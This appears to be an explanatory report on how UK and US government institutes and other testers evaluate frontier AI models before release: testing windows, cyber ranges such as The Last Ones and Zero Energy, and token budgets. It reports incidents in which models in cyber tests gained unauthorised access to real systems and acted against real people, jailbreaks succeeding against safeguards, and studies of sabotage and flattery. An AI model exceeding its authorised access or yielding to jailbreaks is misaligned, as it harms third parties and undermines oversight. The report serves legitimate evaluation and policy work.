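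Much of this work is unpublished, including the US tests of models that developers had not released by May. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes Mythos 5.1 as the first major model that a company withheld from the UK institute before launch. If the Financial Times is right, the institute had tested earlier major models in advance, and most of those released in 2026 have no public report. The 13 models with public results are therefore a minimum for the number tested.

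The institute's own total still suggests that it skips many releases. The nine developers released between four and five models a month in 2026. The institute would have tested roughly a quarter of them if it had kept to its earlier pace of just over one a month.

### How many tests must run at once

If developers release 30 models a year and each needs two weeks of testing, the testing takes 60 weeks. One team testing one model at a time cannot finish that in a year, so a second team would have to test some of the models.

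The real count is higher. Testing 51 models for two weeks each would take 102 weeks, but there are only about 48 weeks from January to early December. An average of 2.1 tests would run at once, so a tester would need at least three teams. For the 34 American models alone, which testers can hope to see before release, the average is 1.4.

The UK institute is large enough to manage that average, but the much smaller US centre would struggle. Skilled staff time is a bigger constraint than the cost of simple runs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a cost of roughly $85 for one 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6, or about $850 for ten.

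Developers also tend to release models in bunches. If every American model had a two-week testing window ending on its release day, the windows for Grok 4.7, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 4 Argon would all have overlapped from 16 to 21 September 2026. Three teams could not have tested all six models without cutting each test short.

The UK institute was badly placed to use those windows because it had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people. It could resume most of its testing only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that by 25 September Anthropic had held back a second model within a month, and that OpenAI was reportedly about to do the same.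 *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited press reports that the White House had lifted its block by 11 October.

### Choosing what to test

Testers cannot examine everything, so they look first for jumps in ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a model that is less capable than the company's larger ones and does not advance its frontier, so a tester short of staff could reasonably skip it. By contrast, in August, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" cyber ability, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

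Choosing models this way relies on the developer's own tests, which are part of what a government wants to check. It can also miss changes in behaviour. Anthropic rated the risk from Sonnet 5's own behaviour as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A weaker model that many people use could do more harm than a stronger one that a few trusted companies use.

Developers who are new to testing also deserve priority, because governments know little about their safeguards. The US centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, and the UK institute announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day. But by late October the institute's blog listed no report on a 2026 model from Google, Meta or xAI, and in November the US centre's page listed none either.

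Open-weight models are also a priority, because a developer can't withdraw them or strengthen their filters once people have downloaded them. The UK institute chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model in cyber tasks when it came out. It gave them five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and ten attempts at The Last Ones.

GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the short tasks. On the cyber range it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute concluded from these results that open models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The US centre also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. It put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind overall, across five fields including hacking. DeepSeek's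 own results had put the model only about two months behind.

When a closed model shows a dangerous ability, the gap gives defenders perhaps half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar ability, but they may have less time. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April, and Kimi K3 completed it a little over three months later, though less reliably. The UK institute also cautioned that its 4-to-7-month finding does not predict how soon open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The institute probably slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them.

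Chinese open-weight models are also the easiest for the US centre to report on. It published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, after the reported halt to its publications. These assessments included American models only for comparison.

### Before release and after it

A test timed to a release can come too late, because companies use their models internally first. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several Anthropic models, including an internal research model, gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release tests. This happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. In October AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

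OpenAI now runs an alignment test that can block a model from internal use. Government testers sometimes see models early too. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). They found weaknesses early enough for the company to fix them before launch, but Anthropic decides when to give them access.

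Developers now often release models in stages. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to everyone on 13 October, and left the same 13-day gap for Gemini 4 Carbon. A test during those 13 days would come after the partners had access but before the public did.

Models also change under the same name. About a month after launching Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the original. It also solved Cooling Tower, a second range that no earlier model had solved (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Anyone who relied on the April result would have underestimated the model by May. The US centre tested a preview of DeepSeek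 V4 Pro in April, almost four months before DeepSeek released the official version on 13 August.

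## Short tests before release: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024

By early 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute had tested an unreleased model, but its progress report that May gave no details of the test. In June Anthropic let the institute test the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart.

The two bodies then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They published a long technical report on each within a month of its release. Both models are now far behind the frontier, but the reports are still useful because the testers described their methods in detail and admitted what they had no time to do.

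### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The two teams ran separate tests on the upgraded Sonnet and gave Anthropic their first findings before the release. In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two bodies were then called, mention "a limited period of access" but do not say how long it lasted. Staff tried each test on a practice set of tasks, fixed the faults they found in their own set-up and then ran the full set. They compared the results with those of the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, which were all already public.

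| Risk area | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical research skills | Results not published |
| Cyber | 40 public hacking challenges, ten attempts each | 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private, ten attempts each; experts coached the model through three tasks |
| Software and AI development | 9 machine-learning tasks, five attempts each | 14 families of tasks, including software engineering and general reasoning |
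| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) | Public and private jailbreaks, on harmful questions and on multi-step tasks |

The US centre relied on public tests, which saved time, but the answers may have been in a model's training data. The UK institute kept most of its hacking tasks private for this reason. The model did slightly worse on the private tasks, but there were too few tasks to tell whether the public ones had been in its training data.

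Both teams counted a hacking task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. This makes sense because a real attacker can usually try again, but a task can then count as solved even if the model rarely succeeds. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once in ten.

The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 American challenges, and the best comparison model solved 14. It solved five of the 14 British tasks at "apprentice" level, meaning one to three years' experience in computer security, and the older Sonnet solved four. A difference of one task is very weak evidence of which model is the better hacker. In biology, the upgraded Sonnet slightly outscored human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools, but it did worse than the experts on laboratory protocols.

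The tests of safeguards gave the clearest result, and a short window was enough to get it. The UK institute reused an attack it had designed for the older Sonnet, without adapting it. The new model complied with 78% of the harmful requests in one public set on a single attempt, and with 98% when the testers tried each request five times.

The coaching was the most in-depth part of the test. One hacking task required the model to exploit three flaws. It consistently found two, but even with extra hints it showed no sign of being able to exploit the third, which involved cryptography. A score of zero alone would not have shown how far the model got. But coaching takes an expert's time, and the institute did it for only three tasks.

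### OpenAI's o1

For o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) used much the same tests and added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models. They did not test safeguards because the version they had lacked some of the protections planned for the public release, so attacks on it would not have reliably shown how well the released model resisted them.

This early version also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, so the testers had to rewrite prompts, add ways for the model to recover from errors, and rerun the full set of tests. Their fixes may not have been enough. In one group of tasks involving tools that might be faulty, o1 succeeded on 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. The model's trouble using tools is a more likely cause of the gap than a real loss of ability.

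o1 solved 18 of the 40 American hacking challenges, and the best comparison model solved 14. The three that only o1 solved all involved cryptography. On the British apprentice-level tasks, o1 solved 36% and the upgraded Sonnet 46%. In the American tests of AI development, which rate a model's improvements from 0% (no progress) to 100% (the best human result), o1 scored 48% and the upgraded Sonnet 49%.

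Specialists from the NSA and CISA helped with the hacking tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security with biology, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Even with that help, the UK institute wrote that time constraints and other limitations left it "not able to provide an assessment of the ceiling of capabilities" for o1.

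The limits on each attempt probably kept o1 from showing its full ability. The US centre stopped each hacking attempt after 100 messages. Halving that limit had lowered the upgraded Sonnet's score by less than one percentage point in the earlier test, but o1 was still solving new tasks after most other models had levelled off. The UK institute later ran experiments on how much raising such limits changes results.

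Cost limited the biology tests too. o1 scored below human experts on 33 questions about cloning DNA when it answered each question once, but matched them when the US centre asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. The centre did not repeat this method on 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences because collecting 12,000 answers from each model, against 660 for the cloning questions, would have cost too much.

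Both reports include the upgraded Sonnet, so they show how much one model's score can change between rounds of testing. Its score for AI development was 57% in November and 49% in December, after the US centre changed the number of attempts and the limits on each. On the British apprentice-level tasks, its score went from five of 14 to six of 13. These shifts of 8 to 10 percentage points are as large as most of the gaps between models in the reports, so only the largest gaps deserve much weight.

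### Four risk areas, little depth in each

Working together let the two bodies cover up to four risk areas in one short period, but covering that many meant that the tests in most areas were shallow. For each kind of test they used one basic design for the software around the model, without tailoring it to individual tasks. The biology questions were mostly multiple choice. When the US centre compared the two formats, models usually scored higher on multiple choice than on open questions. On the upgraded Sonnet, the British hacking tasks left out social engineering (tricking people into giving access), writing malicious software and knowledge of critical infrastructure. Most tasks were at the lowest two of six skill levels.

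The UK institute had just over 30 technical researchers that spring, or about eight for each area if they did nothing else. It could have dropped software development and coached the models through more hacking tasks. But nobody knew where a new model would improve, and a narrower test could have missed o1's gains in cryptography. Broad, shallow tests were a reasonable choice in 2024. The models still failed many fairly easy tasks, so they were unlikely to manage much harder ones, though this reasoning weakens once a model passes the easy tasks.

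In October 2024, the month Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet, the UK's AI Security Institute published its essay on early lessons. The institute asked developers for the deep access described earlier and for enough time to test a model rigorously, check the results and report back before release. It also wanted to test when a model in training passes the previous best, after a major update, and when outside researchers find new ways to get more from a model. By the essay's estimates, the automated tests and limited coaching on Sonnet would take two to four weeks if done one after the other. Trials with volunteers, which both reports recommend as a next step, would take several more weeks.

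The reports came too late to help anyone decide whether to use the models at launch. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its own safety document for o1 but left out the results. The public got those results 13 days after o1's release and the Sonnet results four weeks after Sonnet's.

### OpenAI's cut from months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper's sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested models for it. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* puts the testing time at six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and sometimes less than a week for newer models. One tester called the change "reckless".

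Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had a "good balance" between speed and thoroughness, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Automation explains some of the cut in testing time. In 2022 there were few ready-made tests for dangerous abilities, so OpenAI had to recruit outside experts to explore GPT-4 by hand. By 2025 it could run automated tests on a new model in days, but those tests only check for problems that someone has already thought of.

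### When Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro free to the public on 25 March 2025, with no information about safety testing. According to the campaign group PauseAI, a Google manager explained the omission by calling the release "experimental". A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a safety report was coming. Google did not answer the magazine's questions about whether the UK institute had taken part in the testing.

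Three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page model card, a summary of a model's abilities and tests. It had no substantial detail on outside testing. In July a member of Parliament asked the government whether Google had kept the safety promises that it and other developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The minister, Feryal Clark, answered that the government expected all signatories to stand by their promises, but did not say whether Google had kept them. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) reproduces the reply.

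On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google DeepMind told Fortune that it stood by its testing and reporting. It also told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK institute only after releasing it on 25 March.

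Calling the model experimental made little difference to the risk, since anyone could use it. A test after release could still find flaws for Google to fix before it finished the model, but it could not affect the decision to launch. Google's silence is harder to defend than the late test, because the Seoul promises included openness about whether governments take part in testing, and Google took more than four months to give a one-sentence answer.

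### Testing windows from 2024 to 2026

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists test lengths that developers and testers published up to April 2026. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some entries by hand. Many tests are missing because nobody published their length. The most frequent tester on the list is METR, a non-profit that measures how well models work on their own.

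| Model | Release | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside experts working for OpenAI | About two and a half months before release |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks by METR's account |
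| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute; US centre | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute; US centre | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

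The two figures for o3 agree if the 15 days were working days. OpenAI gave METR more time in the rest of 2025 than it had for GPT-4.5, so the change the Financial Times described did not continue steadily. Anthropic acknowledged that testing of Sonnet 4.5 was rushed, describing "fairly short notice" and a "very rapid turnaround". Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

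Sometimes testers get no time with a model before release, as when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute. American testers did get the model before launch, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. TNW reported that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so American developers were not all refusing it access.

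The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, recommends at least 20 business days for most tests of serious risks. Of the models in the table released after the code, only GPT-5 came close. METR received the first version of GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before release and spent three weeks testing. The 30 days in the American executive order would also be enough if a developer offered all of them.

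Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with more time can design tests for the particular model, fix faults and run the tests again, which makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability or exaggerate one. But the developer has to assign staff to help for longer and may have to delay the release. They suggest basic access for minor updates and the deepest access for models that make a large jump in ability, which would limit those burdens to the releases that matter most.

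Testers can also now do more in a week. The AI Security Institute has spent thousands of hours building tests and can run several exercises at once. But it has much more to test. A hacking attempt in the American tests of 2024 ended after 100 messages, while one British attempt at The Last Ones in 2026 could use 100 million tokens.

The lengths of the two joint tests in 2024 are still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether governments now get less time than they did then. Governments' recent testing windows of about a week are close to METR's six days with o1-preview and far shorter than the months that outside experts had with GPT-4o. The UK institute had eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released ten weeks later.

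## UK cyber tests in 2026: from Claude Mythos Preview to GPT-6.2 Astra

The UK institute can test and report on new models faster in hacking than in any other area. In April 2026 it published findings on two of the world's strongest models within a week of their release. But the models improved so quickly that the tests soon became too easy. By December, OpenAI's latest models had beaten the institute's hardest cyber range, which took five months to build, on their first attempt.

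### Two strong models in April

The institute published its findings on Mythos Preview on 13 April, six days after Anthropic announced the model, when few outsiders could check the company's claims. The institute did not say when its testers first got access, so they may have spent much longer than six days on the tests.

Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, which the institute grades at four levels from "technical non-expert" to expert. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

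Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. The institute built The Last Ones to test models on these longer attacks. Mythos Preview finished the 20-hour attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of its 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The testers had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it was inside. The institute could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

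OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and the institute published its findings on 30 April. The model finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and outperformed Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The difference of one successful attempt on The Last Ones cannot show which model is better at it, because two successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 6% to 51%, which overlaps most of the range for Mythos Preview.

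Judging by the date of The New York Times' report, GPT-5.5 was almost certainly the ChatGPT model that gave the institute's red team hacking tips after about six hours. Safeguards determine how much of the ability measured on a cyber range reaches an ordinary user. A six-hour delay is little protection against a skilled and determined attacker, though most people could not do what the red team did.

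Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview partly to give defenders a head start. Sixteen days later, OpenAI gave a much wider public access to a model with similar hacking skills.

Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence reported that some sceptics thought the fears about Mythos were exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks without causing a catastrophe. This is a fair reply to predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence about the models' abilities, because only about seven weeks had passed and the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards.

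### Why the institute could report so quickly

The institute had done most of the work before either model arrived. It had tracked hacking skills since 2023 and had results for older models, so it could tell at once that Mythos Preview was a large improvement. Between 19 February and 23 March, it had also published results from its first two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the second of which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

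The security company SpecterOps also helped design and build those ranges, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes the institute's thanks for that help.

Hacking tests are also easier to score than most others. A model either finds the hidden text or does not, and software can record how many steps of an attack it has completed. Staff still have to read transcripts to catch cheating, but they don't need to recruit volunteers or ask a panel of experts to mark essays.

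The institute was much slower when these advantages were missing:

| Model | Released | Range results published | Days between | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 13 April | 6 | 3 of 10 on The Last Ones |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 30 April | 7 | 2 of 10 on The Last Ones |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 1 December | 89 | 11 of 11 completed on Zero Energy |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 1 December | 14 | 12 of 12 on Zero Energy |

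GPT-6 Astra came out while the institute had paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident. Zero Energy was a new range, so the institute also had no earlier results to compare with and had to run an older model as a control.

### Biology and behaviour in the same weeks

The AI Security Institute also published three posts that April on how models behave. They covered when models act against their users' intentions (24 April), whether models would sabotage AI safety research (27 April), and how the wording of a question can make a model more likely to flatter the person asking (28 April).

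The institute published nothing on chemistry and biology in 2026 until 26 October, when it released two posts. One was the study of coding agents and biological tools. The other examined a safeguard for open-weight models that work with proteins, in which developers remove dangerous material from the training data. The institute found that this worked well but that further training might undo it. Neither post reported how much a new general-purpose model would help someone make a weapon.

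The public record probably exaggerates the institute's preference for cyber work. The institute may well have tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 for biological risks without saying so, since its 2024 joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet also left out its biology results. It has good reason to be more open about hacking. A company that learns of a new hacking danger can update its software and tighten its passwords within days, but hardly anyone can use a public finding about biological viruses to protect themselves that quickly, and a criminal might learn from it which model to use.

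Still, biology would be slower to test even if the institute published everything, because extra computing can't shorten a trial in which volunteers have to do laboratory work.

Cyber was a sensible priority in April, because models' hacking skills were improving quickly and defenders could act on the results. But the institute chose it partly because the tests were ready. The institute sees hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If that is right, a sudden improvement in hacking is a reason to look for improvements elsewhere. The institute can do that quickly only in areas where it has new tests ready.

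### Zero Energy

When the institute published the Mythos Preview results in April, it warned that networks without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. A month later, according to Shah, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, so a model had now beaten both of the original ranges.

The institute then built a series of harder tests in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. They worked out the likely threats in advance and had the design reviewed, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported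 that SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

A test without a planted attack route is more realistic, but a failure is harder to interpret. On The Last Ones, the designers know the attack is possible and can count how many of the 32 steps a model completes. On a network with no known way in, a model may fail because it lacks skill or because the network is secure. Nobody could be sure that Zero Energy had a solution until a model found one.

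OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Twelve successes out of 12 are consistent with a true success rate of about 76% or more under the test's conditions, which is much stronger evidence than three out of ten.

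The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model use, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt lasted 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin reported that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that it had expected the range to hold for a lot longer.

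The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached its "Critical" level of cyber ability. OpenAI also gives that rating to a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Zero Energy is good evidence of that ability, but weaker evidence of whether the models can exploit unknown flaws in many real systems, because it is one simulated network.

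*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite". September's best model could therefore still improve on Irregular's test, while its success rate on Zero Energy could go no higher.

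### What the December conditions mean

In the test, GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against hacking were off, its target had no security team, and a set-up mistake gave it extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concluded that the result shows a big jump in ability, but not that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. That conclusion is right, though each of the three conditions limits it in a different way.

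Turning off the safeguards was the right choice for measuring ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. They are most relevant to people who could use the model without its usual restrictions, such as OpenAI's own staff, someone who stole the model, or an attacker who got past the safeguards. Some legitimate users also get more help than the public. OpenAI runs a scheme for developers and security teams called Trusted Access for Cyber, and in May it began a limited preview of a special cyber version of GPT-5.5, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The risk to everyone else depends on how well the safeguards hold, which Zero Energy did not test.

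The absence of defenders matters most for large organisations, where a security team might notice strange behaviour during a typical 15-hour attack and cut off the intruder. The model also had no need to hide, so the test cannot show whether it could have worked more quietly. The test is much more realistic for organisations that have good security settings but nobody watching the network at night, which probably includes many smaller companies.

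The set-up error is the most awkward of the three because the institute did not intend it. Gaining greater access is part of an attack, and the models started with some of that access. The result therefore does not show that they would have succeeded every time, or at all, from the intended starting point. The error matters less for comparing models. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same advantage and still failed, and if so, the newer models were much better. Fixing the error and repeating the 12 attempts would cost about $2,000 in model use at the median price.

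The timing of the test may have made such errors harder to correct. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, finishing four days before the launch. Twelve attempts at the median length come to about 185 hours, or nearly eight days, so the institute must have run several at once. Running them in parallel saves time, but they can all start before anyone notices a fault in the first.

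Longer ranges will be harder to fit into short testing windows. A typical GPT-6 Astra attempt took almost two days, so a tester with three working days, as the institute had for Claude Opus 4.6, could start all the attempts together but would not have time to repeat them.

The government responded without waiting for a perfect test. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh wrote that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". This was reasonable advice despite the imperfect testing, because better security takes months to put in place and another strong model was likely to arrive sooner.

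### How long a range lasts

A test is saturated when the best models pass it so reliably that it no longer distinguishes between them. Short hacking challenges are becoming saturated in everyday use as well as in laboratories. RAND, an American research organisation, gave people harder capture-the-flag challenges and eight hours to work on them with chatbots from August 2025. The challenges were very difficult even for participants with some security training. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people with no such training can now solve all of them in under an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

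The ranges did not last much longer:

| Range | First published results | First published solution | Time it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Between 19 February and 23 March | 13 April | 3 to 8 weeks |
| Cooling Tower | Between 19 February and 23 March | 13 May | 7 to 12 weeks |
| Zero Energy | 1 December | 1 December | None |

These dates slightly understate how long the ranges were useful, since the institute had them before it published anything. Zero Energy also arrived late. GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve it, so if it had been ready when that model was released in July, it might have remained unsolved for the eight weeks until GPT-6 Astra's release in September.

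In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At a 4.7-month doubling time, task length slightly more than doubles in the five months that it takes to build a range like Zero Energy, so a range that is just hard enough for the best model when work begins will be too easy by the time it is finished.

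Building the range costs far more than using it. If five people worked on Zero Energy full-time for five months at the institute's top salary of £145,000, their pay would come to about £300,000, or roughly $400,000. That is around 60 times the computing cost of the 23 successful attempts by the two Astra models, which would be about $6,700 at their median prices. The real team may have been larger or smaller, but even one person's pay for those five months would exceed the computing bill.

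The number of teams matters even more than the cost. If each range takes 22 weeks to build and stays unsolved for eight, the institute needs about three teams working at the same time to always have an unsolved range available. At five people per team, that is 15 people, about as many as each of its seven research areas would have if its technical staff were divided evenly. If each range stays unsolved for only three weeks, the institute would need more than seven teams, or over a third of its technical staff. Those people would not be testing models, and some would have to come from work on other risks.

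A range is still useful after a model has beaten it, which reduces the waste. The Last Ones helped the institute measure how far Kimi K3 and other open-weight models trailed the leaders in July. The institute can use Zero Energy the same way once weaker models come close to beating it, and it expects to test other developers' frontier models too. It can also compare how long two models take when both succeed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of GPT-6 Astra's time.

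Adding the defenders that Zero Energy lacked would probably make it harder, for less than the price of a new range. In April the institute was already planning ranges with active monitoring and staff or software that respond to attacks as they happen. A defended version would also answer the question the December test left open for large organisations. But defenders make a test harder to repeat exactly, because a human team learns from each attack and an automated one needs its own testing.

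## How much computing a test needs: UK experiments with larger budgets

A harder cyber range is useful only if testers let the model work long enough to get through it. Testers usually limit the work by capping the number of tokens the model can use, known as the token budget. For years the size of this budget hardly mattered in hacking tests, because models got stuck early and extra tokens only led to more failed steps. That changed with the models of November 2025. The UK institute published two studies in 2026 that measure how much a low budget understates a model's ability.

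### Why a cap lowers the score

A model doing a long task works in steps. At each step it rereads its history, decides what to try next, runs a command and reads the result. If that history is 100,000 tokens long, 25 steps use 2.5 million tokens and 500 steps use 50 million. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, a model that would have succeeded at step 300 scores zero, the same as a model that could not do the task at all.

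A cap on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July 2026, covers 78 of the institute's hacking challenges and 211 software tasks from METR. For each task, it compares the fewest tokens any model used to succeed with the time a skilled person would need. Tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

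Individual tasks vary widely around that line. The institute also offers a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This rule climbs faster than the fitted line, so it is a poor guide to the longest tasks. A firmer figure comes from The Last Ones, a 20-hour attack that no model the institute tested finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

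A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so more tokens do not help by themselves. Software in both studies used compaction, which replaces the older parts of the history with a summary so that the attempt can continue.

### The March study with Irregular

The institute and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private hacking tests on models released before and during November 2025. The institute allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates rose with the budget for all the models, but more for the newer ones, which made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

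The success rate rose with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In the institute's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds roughly 5.4 points. If the trend continued, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

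This smooth line combines many tasks, each with a much more abrupt curve of its own. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, found that successful attempts at any one task tend to use a similar number of tokens. As the budget grows, the chance of solving the task stays near zero, climbs steeply over a narrow range and then flattens. Many short attempts therefore can't replace a long one. If a task takes 30 million tokens, a model capped at 2 million will fail it however often it tries.

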